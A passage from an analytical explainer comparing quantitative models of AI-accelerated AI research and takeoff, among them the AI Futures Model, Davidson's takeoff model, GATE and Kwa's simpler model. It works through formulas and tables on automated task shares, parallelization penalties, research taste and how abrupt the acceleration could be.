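Much of the drop from the AI 2027 supplement's multiplier of 5 comes from the automated coder's weaker definition. If the parallelization penalty applied only to the copies, a superhuman coder with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers would be worth about 164 times the coding labour, and the new formula would give a throughput of 3.8.

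Kwa finds a similar but smaller shrinkage at Anthropic. He calculates that the 2.8-fold productivity gain from eight times as much code speeds up research and development by a factor of about 1.8. The AI Futures Model would give a factor of only 1.4 if the extra code counted as eight times the coding labour.

### Research taste and software progress

The model multiplies throughput by research taste to get research effort:

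research effort = taste × throughput

Research taste varies between people along a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In Lifland's original settings, the top researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste starts at an estimated level and rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

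AI takes over the choices of researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after that replacement. An AI with the median researcher's taste raises the average by only about 12%. With coding fully automated, that would bring the speedup to about 1.9. An AI with the best researcher's taste raises the average 3.4-fold.

A critic objected that a simple average understates the influence of the best researchers, who set the direction for everyone else. The authors had intended to use another kind of average but ran out of time before the release. The same critic doubted that taste keeps rising at the same rate far above the human range. At nine standard deviations above the median, the formula makes ideas nearly 50 times as valuable as those at the median. One of the authors replied that the full model includes an upper limit on taste, and that a survey of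 12 people was roughly consistent with the formula within the human range. The survey provides little evidence about taste above that range.

Research effort then improves software at the rate

growth of S = research effort × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, and β sets how much harder improvements become as S rises. At any given moment, doubling research effort doubles the rate at which software improves. With the median β of 0.315, each tenfold improvement in software requires the total research done so far to roughly double. This corresponds to an r of about 3.2, compared with Davidson's best guess of 1.25. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more coding and improves its research taste, and both speed up further software improvements.

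### When better taste is enough

After AI takes over all AI research, its improving research taste might keep accelerating progress even if the company adds no chips and coding gets no better. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Whether it happens depends on β and on m, the number of tenfold improvements in taste that come from one tenfold improvement in software.

The median m is 0.248, so software that is ten times as efficient comes with taste that is about 1.8 times as good. But the next tenfold improvement in software takes about 2.1 times as much research as the last one, so it also takes longer. In general, the time for each doubling of research speed changes by a factor of

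b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median values give 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Each doubling takes less time than the last when m is larger than β, which happens in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings. In 17% of the simulations, b is below 0.7, so the acceleration is at least as strong as in the AI 2027 takeoff model.

Most of the difference from the older model comes from slower growth in AI's research taste. The estimate of m is based on how quickly AI passed through the human range in other areas and on surveys of how much researchers differ. Neither measures AI's research taste directly, and Lifland told Filan that essentially nobody had publicly studied how fast it improves.

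Takeoff can still be fast without a taste-only singularity because the company keeps adding chips. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. His own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips and with the wider economy.

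### Why the early speedups shrank

The authors ran the old timelines model and the new one with median settings to see when each would produce a superhuman coder. The old model gave January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031, which is between three and five years later. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

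| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| A limited supply of experiment compute | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The two years in the first row come from adding diminishing returns and lowering the multipliers for the period before the superhuman coder. The programming error in the interpolation caused about half of the excess in the old multipliers. The other half came from assuming that the logarithm of the multiplier rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, which was more optimistic than modelling coding tasks explicitly.

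The old code reached a multiplier of 3.1 halfway to the superhuman coder. In the new model, by the calculation above, automating all coding raises throughput by a factor of only 1.7. Three successive limits reduce how much extra code speeds up research: the coding tasks that AI can't do, the penalty for parallel work and the supply of chips. Before full automation, AI's research taste does little to offset them.

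The new model changed the authors' views more than any new evidence about AI did, but their personal forecasts moved less than the model's output. Lifland had already distrusted the old model enough to put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030, and he told Filan that he later moved his forecasts back by roughly one to three years.

### Criticism of its complexity

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to METR's note. Kwa mainly objects to the one that sets how much easier each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and he thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine its value.

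His alternative has eight parameters and no time horizons. It treats research as a single kind of work, lets people move to the tasks AI can't do, and multiplies labour by 1/(1−f). AI never fully automates research in this model, but in the median simulation it does 99% of AI research in 2032. Kwa concludes that the original model's results are fairly robust to simplification, which makes its complexity less of a problem for forecasting dates. His version can't replace the original for forecasting takeoff, because it leaves out research taste.

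Kwa also disagrees with Lifland about how far compute can replace labour. Lifland chose a ρₓ slightly below zero because at exactly zero, unlimited compute would allow unlimited progress even with today's staff. Kwa does not find that so implausible. He argues that researchers with unlimited compute might build superintelligence within weeks and then find algorithms that would otherwise take people billions of years. He adds that the choice hardly affects his results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters.

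Lifland accepts that the forecast depends heavily on intuition. He told Filan that this will be unavoidable until forecasters can agree on which trend to extrapolate and what level would mean full coding automation. Kwa had suggested coding uplift as a better measure. Lifland at first doubted that it would narrow the range much, because there was so little data, but he and his colleagues had adopted it by mid-2026.

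Another criticism is that the model has a fixed set of coding tasks, so it can't represent a company that uses AI-written code for work it would never have bothered to do before. By October 2025, according to one estimate, AI was writing more than 70% of Anthropic's code, but most of it had little value. A simple count of AI-written code would therefore overstate the coding share.

### Shorter timelines in 2026

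Three months after the release, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

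Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which shows why the authors wanted another way to set the requirement.

### The three-parameter uplift model

In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when coding will be fully automated, one based on coding uplift and one on the leading AI company's revenue. The authors give uplift the most weight. They also published a simple version that anyone can work out by hand, in which the extra speed from AI, or uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

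months until full coding automation = d × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

U₀ is coding uplift today, U₁ is the uplift at which AI could replace all the coders, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians are U₀ = 2, U₁ = 20 and d = 5, which give about 21 months. He set U₁ below the full model's 32 because AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months |
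|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |

The required uplift matters less than the other two numbers, which are both hard to measure. The 1.2 in the last row is the top of the range from a METR experiment. METR considers that range too low because the people who expected most from AI were less willing to take part. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The survey results alone imply a doubling time of about two months, but this was lengthened because the model behind the second survey was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend.

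The two surveys are also hard to compare because the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo is right that a constant tendency to exaggerate would not explain such fast growth, but a change in who answered could explain some of it. Better experiments may not settle the matter. Filan, who works at METR, told Lifland that the organization has struggled to measure uplift because so few people will give up AI for the comparison.

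One reader objected that AI speeding up human coders doesn't prove that it can work without them. The model's formula partly supports this. At ρ = −2, coding uplift can reach 20 when AI does about 86% of coding tasks, if it does them in unlimited amounts. Uplift could therefore seem high enough for full automation while people still did the hardest seventh of the tasks. The full version of the model fits the coding curve to today's uplift and its growth rate, then finds the point at which AI can do every task, so it doesn't rely on a fixed threshold.

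The three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his values for uplift. The three methods also share the rest of the model, including its forecasts of chips and staff.

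The overall dates moved only slightly earlier. The AI Futures Model assumes that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates make no allowance for a government slowing the work down.

### Time to train the next model

In the original version, discovering a better algorithm raised effective compute at once, so AI immediately became better at coding and choosing experiments. In practice, most of that benefit comes only after a company trains a new model with the algorithm. The mid-2026 revision therefore also simulates the leading model's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

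The delay matters most when research is already fast. If software efficiency would otherwise double every few weeks, a training run of several months holds back the AI doing the research, however quickly it finds new algorithms. One author takes the earlier omission as a sign that the model may lack other steps that can't be rushed. He therefore gives a 25% chance that takeoff, measured from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, must take at least six months.

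New evidence on research taste had the opposite effect. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised his expected rate of improvement in AI's taste by about 10%, and his estimate of the best researchers' advantage over the median from 3.7 to 4.

Making both changes would raise m from 0.248 to about 0.29 if everything else stayed at its December values. Each doubling of research speed from taste alone would then take 7% longer than the one before, instead of 20%. Kokotajlo expects AI's taste to improve faster still. With his estimates for taste and the same β, m would be about 0.38, and each doubling would take about 11% less time than the last. Whether taste alone can keep research accelerating therefore depends on modest differences in how fast AI's taste is expected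 to improve.

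## The same automated share put through each rule

The takeoff models differ in so many ways at once that their forecasts can't show which choice makes the difference. It is easier to see if the same automated share goes through one formula and only one choice changes at a time:

input = (f·s^ρ + (1−f)·h^ρ)^(1/ρ)

progress = input^λ

Here s is the amount of work AI does on each automated task, and h is the amount people do on each remaining task. Both are relative to the amount people did on each task before AI. If everyone moves from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, h = 1/(1−f). If nobody moves, h = 1.

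This is a device for comparison, and no model uses it whole. It leaves out experiment compute, research taste and diminishing returns.

Several familiar rules are special cases. With ρ = −1 and nobody moving, the formula becomes

input = 1/(f/s + 1−f)

which is exactly Amdahl's law. With unlimited AI and everyone moving, it gives the upper bound in Davidson's model. As ρ approaches negative infinity, only the scarcest work counts, so the input multiplier is whichever is smaller, s or h.

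Kwa uses the last of these rules in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He assumes that AI is never the bottleneck, so the speedup is 1/(1−f). He also calls this Amdahl's law, but it matches the original law only if AI is unlimited. At f = 90% and s = 30, the original law gives a speedup of 7.7, while Kwa's rule gives 10.

The next table uses Davidson's ρ of −0.5 and an s of 30, the speed advantage that Kokotajlo and Lifland require of a superhuman coder. The last column shows the progress multiplier, and the others show input multipliers.

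| Automated share (f) | s = 30, nobody moves | s = 30, everyone moves | Unlimited AI, everyone moves | s = 30, everyone moves, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.1 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 14 | 26 | 1,000 | 5.1 |

### Finite speed limits the top of the curve

If everyone moves to the tasks that aren't automated, raising s from 30 to infinity adds about 10% to the input multiplier when f is 20%, but makes it 38 times as large when f is 90%. Because ρ is negative, each of the two terms inside the brackets measures how much one group of tasks holds research back. At s = 30, the automated tasks account for 5% of the total when f is 20%, 21% when f is 50% and 84% when f is 90%. From about f = 74% onwards, they hold research back more than the tasks done by people.

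If AI did all the research, the input multiplier would be about s, so its maximum depends on how much AI a company can run.

Kokotajlo and Lifland project that in 2027 the leading company in their scenario could run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, which they consider equivalent to 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best human. At the milestone's 30 agents per human researcher, s would be 900 (30 × 30) if the agents divided all the work among themselves. The input multiplier would then be 1.9 at f = 20%, 7.3 at f = 50% and about 260 at f = 90%.

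Davidson expects far more AI than that. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, his best guesses imply enough computing power to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time someone trains the first one, while only tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI. That many AGIs would be more than enough to approach the upper bound, since s has to be about 280,000 to get within 10% of it at f = 90%.

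However, the 10 trillion depends on AGI taking a lot of compute to train, since a company with enough compute for an enormous training run can also run an enormous number of copies. Davidson notes that if training took less than 10^28 operations, there might be too few AGIs to speed up research much. If AGI needed less training compute, s would therefore be lower when AI first automates most of research.

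Holding s at 30 also implicitly requires more computing power as f rises. Total AI work is f·s, which is 6 times the original human workforce's output at f = 20% and 27 times at f = 90%. If the total stayed at 15 times, its value at f = 50%, each automated task would get less AI work as f rose, and the input multiplier at f = 90% would be 16 instead of 26.

Finite speed also changes how much new staff add to research input. In Davidson's model, the effects of hiring and automation multiply, so if each doubles research input, the two together quadruple it. In the formula, the effects also multiply when AI is unlimited. But with s fixed at 30, doubling the number of people raises input by 92% at f = 20%, 70% at f = 50% and only 10% at f = 90%.

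### Reallocation lifts the middle

With s = 30, moving everyone to the remaining tasks makes the input multiplier 1.2 times as large at f = 20%. The gain peaks at about 2.2 times at f = 76%, then falls to 1.1 times at f = 99%. It is small when AI does little of the research because that frees few people, and small when AI does nearly all of it because the remaining human tasks no longer hold research back much.

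This hump exists only because the supply of AI is finite. With unlimited AI, the gain from moving people keeps growing with f and reaches tenfold at f = 90%.

Partial reallocation gives a company much of the benefit of complete reallocation. If half of the freed people find useful work on the remaining tasks, the input multiplier at s = 30 and f = 50% is 4.0, compared with 2.9 if nobody moves and 5.1 if everyone does. At f = 90% it is 23, close to the 26 for complete reallocation. Davidson's assumption that everyone moves at once therefore matters less at high automated shares than it seems to, provided that AI speed is finite.

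Epoch considers *GATE*'s no-reallocation case extremely conservative and its complete-reallocation case relatively aggressive. *GATE* leaves out intermediate cases because its planner would then have to assign workers based on when AI was likely to take over each task.

### The penalty compresses every difference

At λ = 0.5, the progress multiplier is the square root of the input multiplier. At f = 90%, this penalty narrows the range in the first table from 14 to 1,000 (70-fold) down to 3.8 to 32 (about eightfold). Davidson's λ of 0.7 narrows the range less. With s = 30 and everyone moving, it gives progress multipliers of 1.5, 3.1 and 9.8 for the three shares.

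A single λ also does not distinguish between faster AI and more copies of it. In the AI 2027 supplement's second estimate for the superhuman AI researcher, 30 times the speed and 30 times the workers together make progress 21 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. That λ would understate the effect of an s of 30 if the gain came entirely from speed, and overstate it if the gain came entirely from copies.

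It also matters whether the penalty comes before or after the limit from experiment compute. In the AI Futures Model it applies to coding labour before that labour is combined with chips, whereas Davidson applies it to the combined research input. As an illustration, suppose that all research labour combined with chips in the way that coding does in the AI Futures Model, with the weight of 0.66 on chips that follows from Lifland's figures. With s = 30, everyone moving and λ = 0.5, the results are:

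| Automated share (f) | Penalty before the compute limit | Penalty after the compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited labour | 15 | 3.8 |

The order hardly matters until labour is extremely abundant. The compute limit matters much sooner, reducing the progress multiplier at f = 90% from 5.1 to about 1.7.

### Bottlenecks matter less when AI is finite

The models also use different values of ρ. The next table shows how the input multiplier varies with ρ when everyone moves. The first three result columns use s = 30.

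| ρ | f = 20% | f = 50% | f = 90% | f = 90%, unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (Davidson) | 1.8 | 5.1 | 26 | 1,000 |
| −0.65 (GATE, for all labour) | 1.7 | 4.6 | 26 | 350 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 25 | 100 |
| −2 (AI Futures Model, for coding) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 22 | 32 |
| −∞ (Kwa) | 1.25 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

With unlimited AI, lowering the substitution parameter from −0.5 to −2 cuts the multiplier at f = 90% from 1,000 to 32. With s = 30, the multiplier falls only from 26 to 22.

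This is because AI then does 30 times as much of each automated task as people used to, and people do 10 times as much of each remaining task as before, so the increases differ only threefold. At f = 50% they differ 15-fold, and ρ matters more. A dispute about bottlenecks late in automation is therefore partly about how much AI a company will be able to run.

### When people should return to automated tasks

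The simple formula needs a correction when AI does nearly all of the research. As f rises, people crowd onto fewer tasks. At f = 1−1/s, each remaining task gets as much work from people as each automated task gets from AI. With s = 30, this happens at about 97%. Beyond that point, the company would do better to spread people over all the tasks again, so that every task gets the same amount of work. AI contributes f·s and people contribute 1, so

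input = 1 + f·s

whatever the value of ρ. At f = 99%, this gives 30.7, while the simple formula gives 30.3. The simple formula even starts to fall at about 98.5%, as if further automation slowed research down.

The correction is tiny for s = 30 but larger when AI is slower. With s = 3, it applies once f reaches 67%, and at f = 90% it raises the input multiplier from 3.3 to 3.7.

Davidson's definition of automation avoids the problem by requiring AI to at least keep pace with people. In GATE and the AI Futures Model, people and AI can work on the same task, so people who are free to move return to automated tasks when they are more useful there.

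### Where each model fits

The next table places the models side by side. "No counterpart" means that the model has no quantity that could go into the formula.

| Model | Horizontal axis | What it multiplies | AI speed (s) | Reallocation | Penalty (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Share of cognitive research tasks | Research input | Varies with runtime compute, but AI at least keeps pace with people | Everyone moves at once | 0.7, on research input |
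| GATE | Share of all labour tasks, with no counterpart for research | World output | Varies by task and with runtime compute | Everyone moves or nobody does | No counterpart for research labour; 0.14 on research spending |
| AI 2027 supplement | Capability milestones, with no counterpart for a share | Speed of software progress | 30 times the speed and 30 agents per researcher, by definition | No counterpart | No counterpart; crowding is part of the estimated multipliers |
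| AI Futures Model | Share of coding tasks, with research taste separate | Coding labour, which then feeds into experiments | Varies with runtime compute and AI's ability | Everyone moves at once | 0.5, on coding labour |
| Kwa's simpler model | Share of AI research tasks | Research labour | Never a constraint | Everyone moves at once | 0.096 to 0.35, which also covers limited compute |

Kwa derives his labour exponent from two assumptions. He expects doubling both labour and compute to make research 1.7 to 2 times as productive, so their exponents add up to between 0.8 and 1. He also assumes that labour accounts for 12% to 35% of that total. Elsewhere he uses 0.55 for labour, but the two values are compatible if the smaller exponent also includes a parallelization penalty. With λ = 0.5, for example, 0.55 becomes about 0.28, which is inside the range his assumptions imply.

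The AI 2027 supplement and the AI Futures Model need an extra assumption to be compared with the other models at the same share of automated research. This comparison assumes that coding used to take up half of research, so an AI that does all the coding has an f of 50%. The table shows progress multipliers.

| Model | f = 20% | f = 50% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, without the compute limit | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.6 to 4.3 | 5 to 130 |
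| AI 2027 supplement | No counterpart | 5 | No counterpart |
| AI Futures Model, coding only | 1.1 | 1.7 | No counterpart |
| Kwa's simpler model | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| GATE | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |

At f = 50%, the multipliers run from 1.1 to 5. Much of the spread comes from the limit set by experiment compute, which Kwa's exponent includes and the range for Davidson's model leaves out. The AI 2027 supplement's multiplier of 5 is above Davidson's upper bound because most of it comes from using chips better, which Davidson's rule for labour doesn't include. The AI Futures Model has no entry at f = 90% because at that share AI would also have to take over much of the work of choosing experiments, which the model represents through research taste.

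GATE's nearest equivalent is the share of labour tasks automated across the whole economy. If AI took over half of those tasks and did 30 times as much work on each, software would improve about 15% faster, assuming GATE's default settings, complete reallocation, unchanged capital and the same share of output going to research. The increase would be about 5% if AI took over 20% of tasks, and about 34% if it took over 90%. These figures don't belong in the table because automating half of the world's labour is a far larger change than automating half of AI research.

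The models also use different baselines. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure their multiplier against the staff that the leading company would have had if AI had never automated any research. If AI led the company to stop hiring, measuring against its actual staff would give a higher multiplier for the same progress.

### From a measured speedup back to a share

Companies can estimate how much more work their researchers get done more easily than they can list every research task and check who does it. Kwa therefore suggests in his note for METR that forecasters ask employees about their speedup and work out f from the answer. The result depends heavily on the rule. An input multiplier of 2 could mean any of these shares:

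| Rule | Automated share |
|---|---|
| Davidson's upper bound | 21% |
| ρ = −0.5, s = 30, everyone moves | 24% |
| ρ = −0.5, s = 30, nobody moves | 36% |
| ρ = −2, unlimited AI, everyone moves | 37% |
| Kwa's rule | 50% |
| Amdahl's law, s = 30 | 52% |

For January 2026, Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks, which gives a speedup of 1.33 to 2 under his rule. Under Davidson's upper bound, the same speedups would mean that AI was doing only 9% to 21% of research. A forecaster who takes an automated share from one model and puts it into another can therefore start the forecast with the wrong current speedup.

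## When the acceleration looks abrupt

A takeoff can be both continuous and fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, counts the AI researcher Paul Christiano among those who expect a gradual takeoff. He expects dramatic acceleration, but without sudden jumps. Scott Alexander, who reviewed Davidson's model on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is far too steep to ski.

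To compare models, abruptness needs a measure. A simple one is the time the multiplier takes to go from 2 to 10. That time can be short because the multiplier bends sharply upward as the automated share rises, or because the share itself rises quickly. With Kwa's 1/(1−f) rule, the two effects combine as follows:

growth rate of the multiplier = (yearly rise in f)/(1−f)

If f rises by 16 percentage points a year, the multiplier grows at a rate of 32% a year when f is 50% and 160% a year when f is 90%. If f rises twice as fast, both rates double.

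### A steady rise over five years

Suppose the automated share rises steadily from 20% to 100% over five years. The table shows when the multiplier passes 2 and 10 under several rules. The rows with λ show progress multipliers, and the others show input multipliers.

| Rule | Passes 2 after | Passes 10 after | Time from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, s = 30 | 2.0 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
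| ρ = −0.5, s = 30, everyone moves | 0.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.7 years |
| The same, with λ = 0.7 | 0.8 years | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |
| The same, with λ = 0.5 | 1.5 years | Never | – |
| 1/(1−f), unlimited AI | 1.9 years | 4.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Davidson's upper bound | Almost at once | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |

The first two rules reach a multiplier of 10 more than a year and a half apart, but both take a little over two and a half years to rise from 2 to 10. Here the choice of rule affects when the acceleration happens more than how abrupt it is. The parallelization penalty is the exception, because with λ = 0.5 the multiplier can't exceed the square root of 30, or about 5.5. To reach 10, AI would need to do at least 100 times as much of each task.

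The rules differ more after the multiplier passes 10. Under Amdahl's law, it goes from 10 to 20 in four months, while under the CES rule in the second row this takes a year. Under the 1/(1−f) rule, which assumes unlimited AI speed, it goes from 10 to 100 in just under seven months and from 100 to 1,000 in three weeks. Each tenfold increase requires AI to take over nine tenths of the tasks that people still do. If automation proceeds at a steady pace, each increase takes a tenth as long as the one before. If AI speed is finite, the multiplier can't rise above about s.

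All these times scale with the five years. If the share rose from 20% to 100% in one year, the multiplier would go from 2 to 10 in about six months under Amdahl's law. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects 1.5 years, at full speed, between an automated coder and AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If coding was half of research before it was automated, and AI took over the other half steadily during those 1.5 years, the multiplier would go from 2 to 10 in about 15 months.

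### When faster research speeds up automation

In the five-year example, the automated share rises at the same pace no matter how fast research goes. But faster research should sooner produce AI that can take over the next tasks. Davidson illustrates this feedback with a toy model in his summary for Open Philanthropy.

Let x be the remaining distance to full automation, which starts at 1 and ends at 0. Without help from AI, research covers this distance at a speed of 1, so it takes one unit of time. With AI, the speed is 1/x. A small step of length dx then takes x·dx, and adding up the remaining steps gives

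time left = x²/2

The whole distance takes half a unit of time. The last fifth takes 0.2²/2 = 0.02 units, or 4% of the total, while the first fifth takes 36%.

If x is the share of tasks that AI can't do yet, the speed 1/x equals 1/(1−f). Starting from f = 20%, the remaining distance is 0.8, which takes 0.32 units of time with AI and 0.8 without. This is a 2.5-fold reduction, the same as in Davidson's full simulation.

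If takeoff from 20% to 100% again lasts five years, the multiplier in the toy model passes 2 after 3.0 years and 10 after 4.9. Going from 2 to 10 takes 1.9 years, compared with 2.5 under the steady rise, and going from 10 to 100 takes four weeks instead of nearly seven months. Feedback therefore makes the acceleration later and more abrupt, even though the formula for the multiplier is the same.

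A parallelization penalty weakens the effect. If the speed is (1/x)^λ, the last fifth takes 0.2^(1+λ) of the total time, which is 9% for λ = 0.5 and 20% for λ = 0, where there is no acceleration. Alexander found something similar when he tried different settings in the online version of Davidson's model. Most changes moved the dates but left the sharp upward bend in software progress, while a λ close to zero removed it. So did the model's "conservative" settings, even after he restored the penalty and the bottleneck between tasks to their usual values.

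Unlike the toy model, the full simulation includes the growing difficulty of research. In its median results, software doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away. Progress is about 2.4 times as fast as that two years before full automation and 14 times as fast one year before. Interpolating between Davidson's figures gives roughly a year and a half for the speedup to rise from 2 to 10. Part of the increase comes from hiring more researchers, so AI's own contribution would take somewhat longer to grow that much.

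### When the last tasks take longest

Projecting a steady or accelerating rise in the automated share means assuming that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which they are harder. Production generates data, which allow AI to take over more tasks, and those tasks generate more data. On a long time scale, automation seems to take off suddenly, but it slows more and more once AI does about 95% of tasks. The share left to people shrinks as a power of time, t^(−a), where a depends on how the feedback works.

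That model describes tasks across an economy, but if AI research followed the same pattern, the multiplier would never rise abruptly. Under the 1/(1−f) rule, it would grow as t^a, with no ceiling. If a were 1 and the multiplier reached 2 after two years, it would reach 10 after ten years and 100 after a century.

People might also keep some tasks permanently. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work with AI agents and treats the novel part of a project as the part that extra agents can't speed up. If a tenth of research stayed novel in this sense, an s of 30 would give a multiplier of at most 7.7. In the five-year example, the multiplier would pass 2 on schedule and then level off before it reached 10.

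### Kinks built into the models

Some abruptness comes from the shape a modeller chooses for the automation curve. In *GATE*, the curve has a corner at the threshold where automation starts, and the FLOP gap determines how sharp the corner is.

Epoch recommends a gap of about 20,000-fold to about 400-million-fold. A wider gap makes automation start earlier and rise more gently. At the narrow end of the range, automation starts at about 10^32 operations, and each further tenfold increase automates about 21% of all tasks. At the wide end, it starts at about 10^28 operations, and each tenfold increase automates about 10%. Epoch warns that a gap below the recommended range may make the automation schedule too "jumpy".

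The corner is less sharp in output than in the automated share. GATE counts a task as possible to automate as soon as AI can do it with the maximum amount of extra runtime compute. At that point a digital worker is still extremely expensive, so the planner has little reason to run many of them until larger training runs lower the cost.

The width of the gap matters just as much in Davidson's model. Suppose effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, and the share of research that AI does rises linearly with its logarithm. A gap of 10,000 takes eight years to cross, and under Amdahl's law with s = 30, the multiplier rises from 2 to 10 in about four of those years. With a gap of 100, the same rise takes two years.

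Davidson's model also has a kink when investors "wake up" to AI. Alexander regards the single wake-up date as a convenience and expects a more gradual awakening. After that date, human investment alone would increase the largest training run about fivefold a year, slowing to about 2.5-fold once companies can't devote a larger fraction of chips to it. This slowdown hides some of AI's contribution, because AI speeds up progress just as an easy source of growth runs out.

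In the AI 2027 supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate the multiplier exponentially between milestones to avoid jumps. With their median estimates of how long each step would take humans alone, the multiplier rises from 5 to 10 in three months and from 10 to 100 in about five more. The forecast starts at 5, so it doesn't show how long the rise from 2 to 5 takes.

The interpolation makes the multiplier's growth rate change suddenly at the milestones, although the multiplier never falls. Just before the superhuman AI researcher arrives, the multiplier is growing at a rate that would double it in 25 days. Just afterwards, its doubling time is 12 weeks, because the next gap takes much more research.

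The supplement allows one real jump, from a multiplier of 5 straight to 25, in the 15% of cases where the first gap takes no time. Davidson's smooth model has no equivalent, although he puts the chance of a substantial jump around human-level AI at about 6%. By "substantial" he means more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace happening all at once.

### How the choice of axis changes the picture

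The next table follows the five-year example year by year. "Time per loop" is how long one pass through the research loop takes under Amdahl's law, compared with before AI. The CES column uses ρ = −0.5 and lets everyone move. Both rules use s = 30.

| Year | Automated share | Multiplier, Amdahl's law | Time per loop, Amdahl's law | Multiplier, CES rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.2 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
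| 1 | 36% | 1.5 | 0.65 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 52% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 68% | 2.9 | 0.34 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 84% | 5.3 | 0.19 | 21 |
| 5 | 100% | 30 | 0.03 | 30 |

The Amdahl multiplier rises slowly for four years and then sharply. It curves upward even on a logarithmic scale, because it grows more than fivefold in the last year. But the time per loop falls in a straight line, by about 0.15 each year. A manager who tracked how long projects took would therefore see steady improvement, even as the number of projects completed per year jumped.

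The CES multiplier nearly doubles every year for four years, so it looks like ordinary exponential growth on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, it curves upward until year 4, then grows more slowly as AI's finite speed becomes the limit.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds the same ambiguity in measures of AI ability. He points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. An AI's average time between mistakes could go to infinity on a particular date, but this would only mean that its success rate had reached 100%.

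Effective compute is another possible horizontal axis. Suppose effective compute grows 10,000-fold over the five-year example, and the share rises linearly with its logarithm. Then AI can do 60% of research with 1% of the effective compute that full automation takes. On an ordinary compute scale, the share rises steeply at first and then slowly. On a logarithmic scale, or plotted against the date, it is a straight line.

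Measurements can also make the change look sudden or gradual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own AI grew 100-fold in six months. It also cites Anthropic's comparison of AI and human research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The companies measured different things, but the first figure alone could suggest a sudden change and the second a gradual one.

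In Davidson's median results, world output doubles about every eight months in the year before full automation, far more slowly than software. He notes that even this rate is probably too fast, because the model assumes that companies deploy AI without delay.

The automated share also stops being a useful axis when it reaches 100%, because progress could still speed up or slow down while the share stays flat. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) measures acceleration after that point by the growth rate of software quality, A. This growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), where β sets how much harder research becomes as software improves. When software becomes ten times better, progress speeds up to about 1.6 times its earlier rate if λ is 0.2 larger than β, and slows to about 0.6 times that rate if λ is 0.2 smaller.

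### What delays do to abruptness

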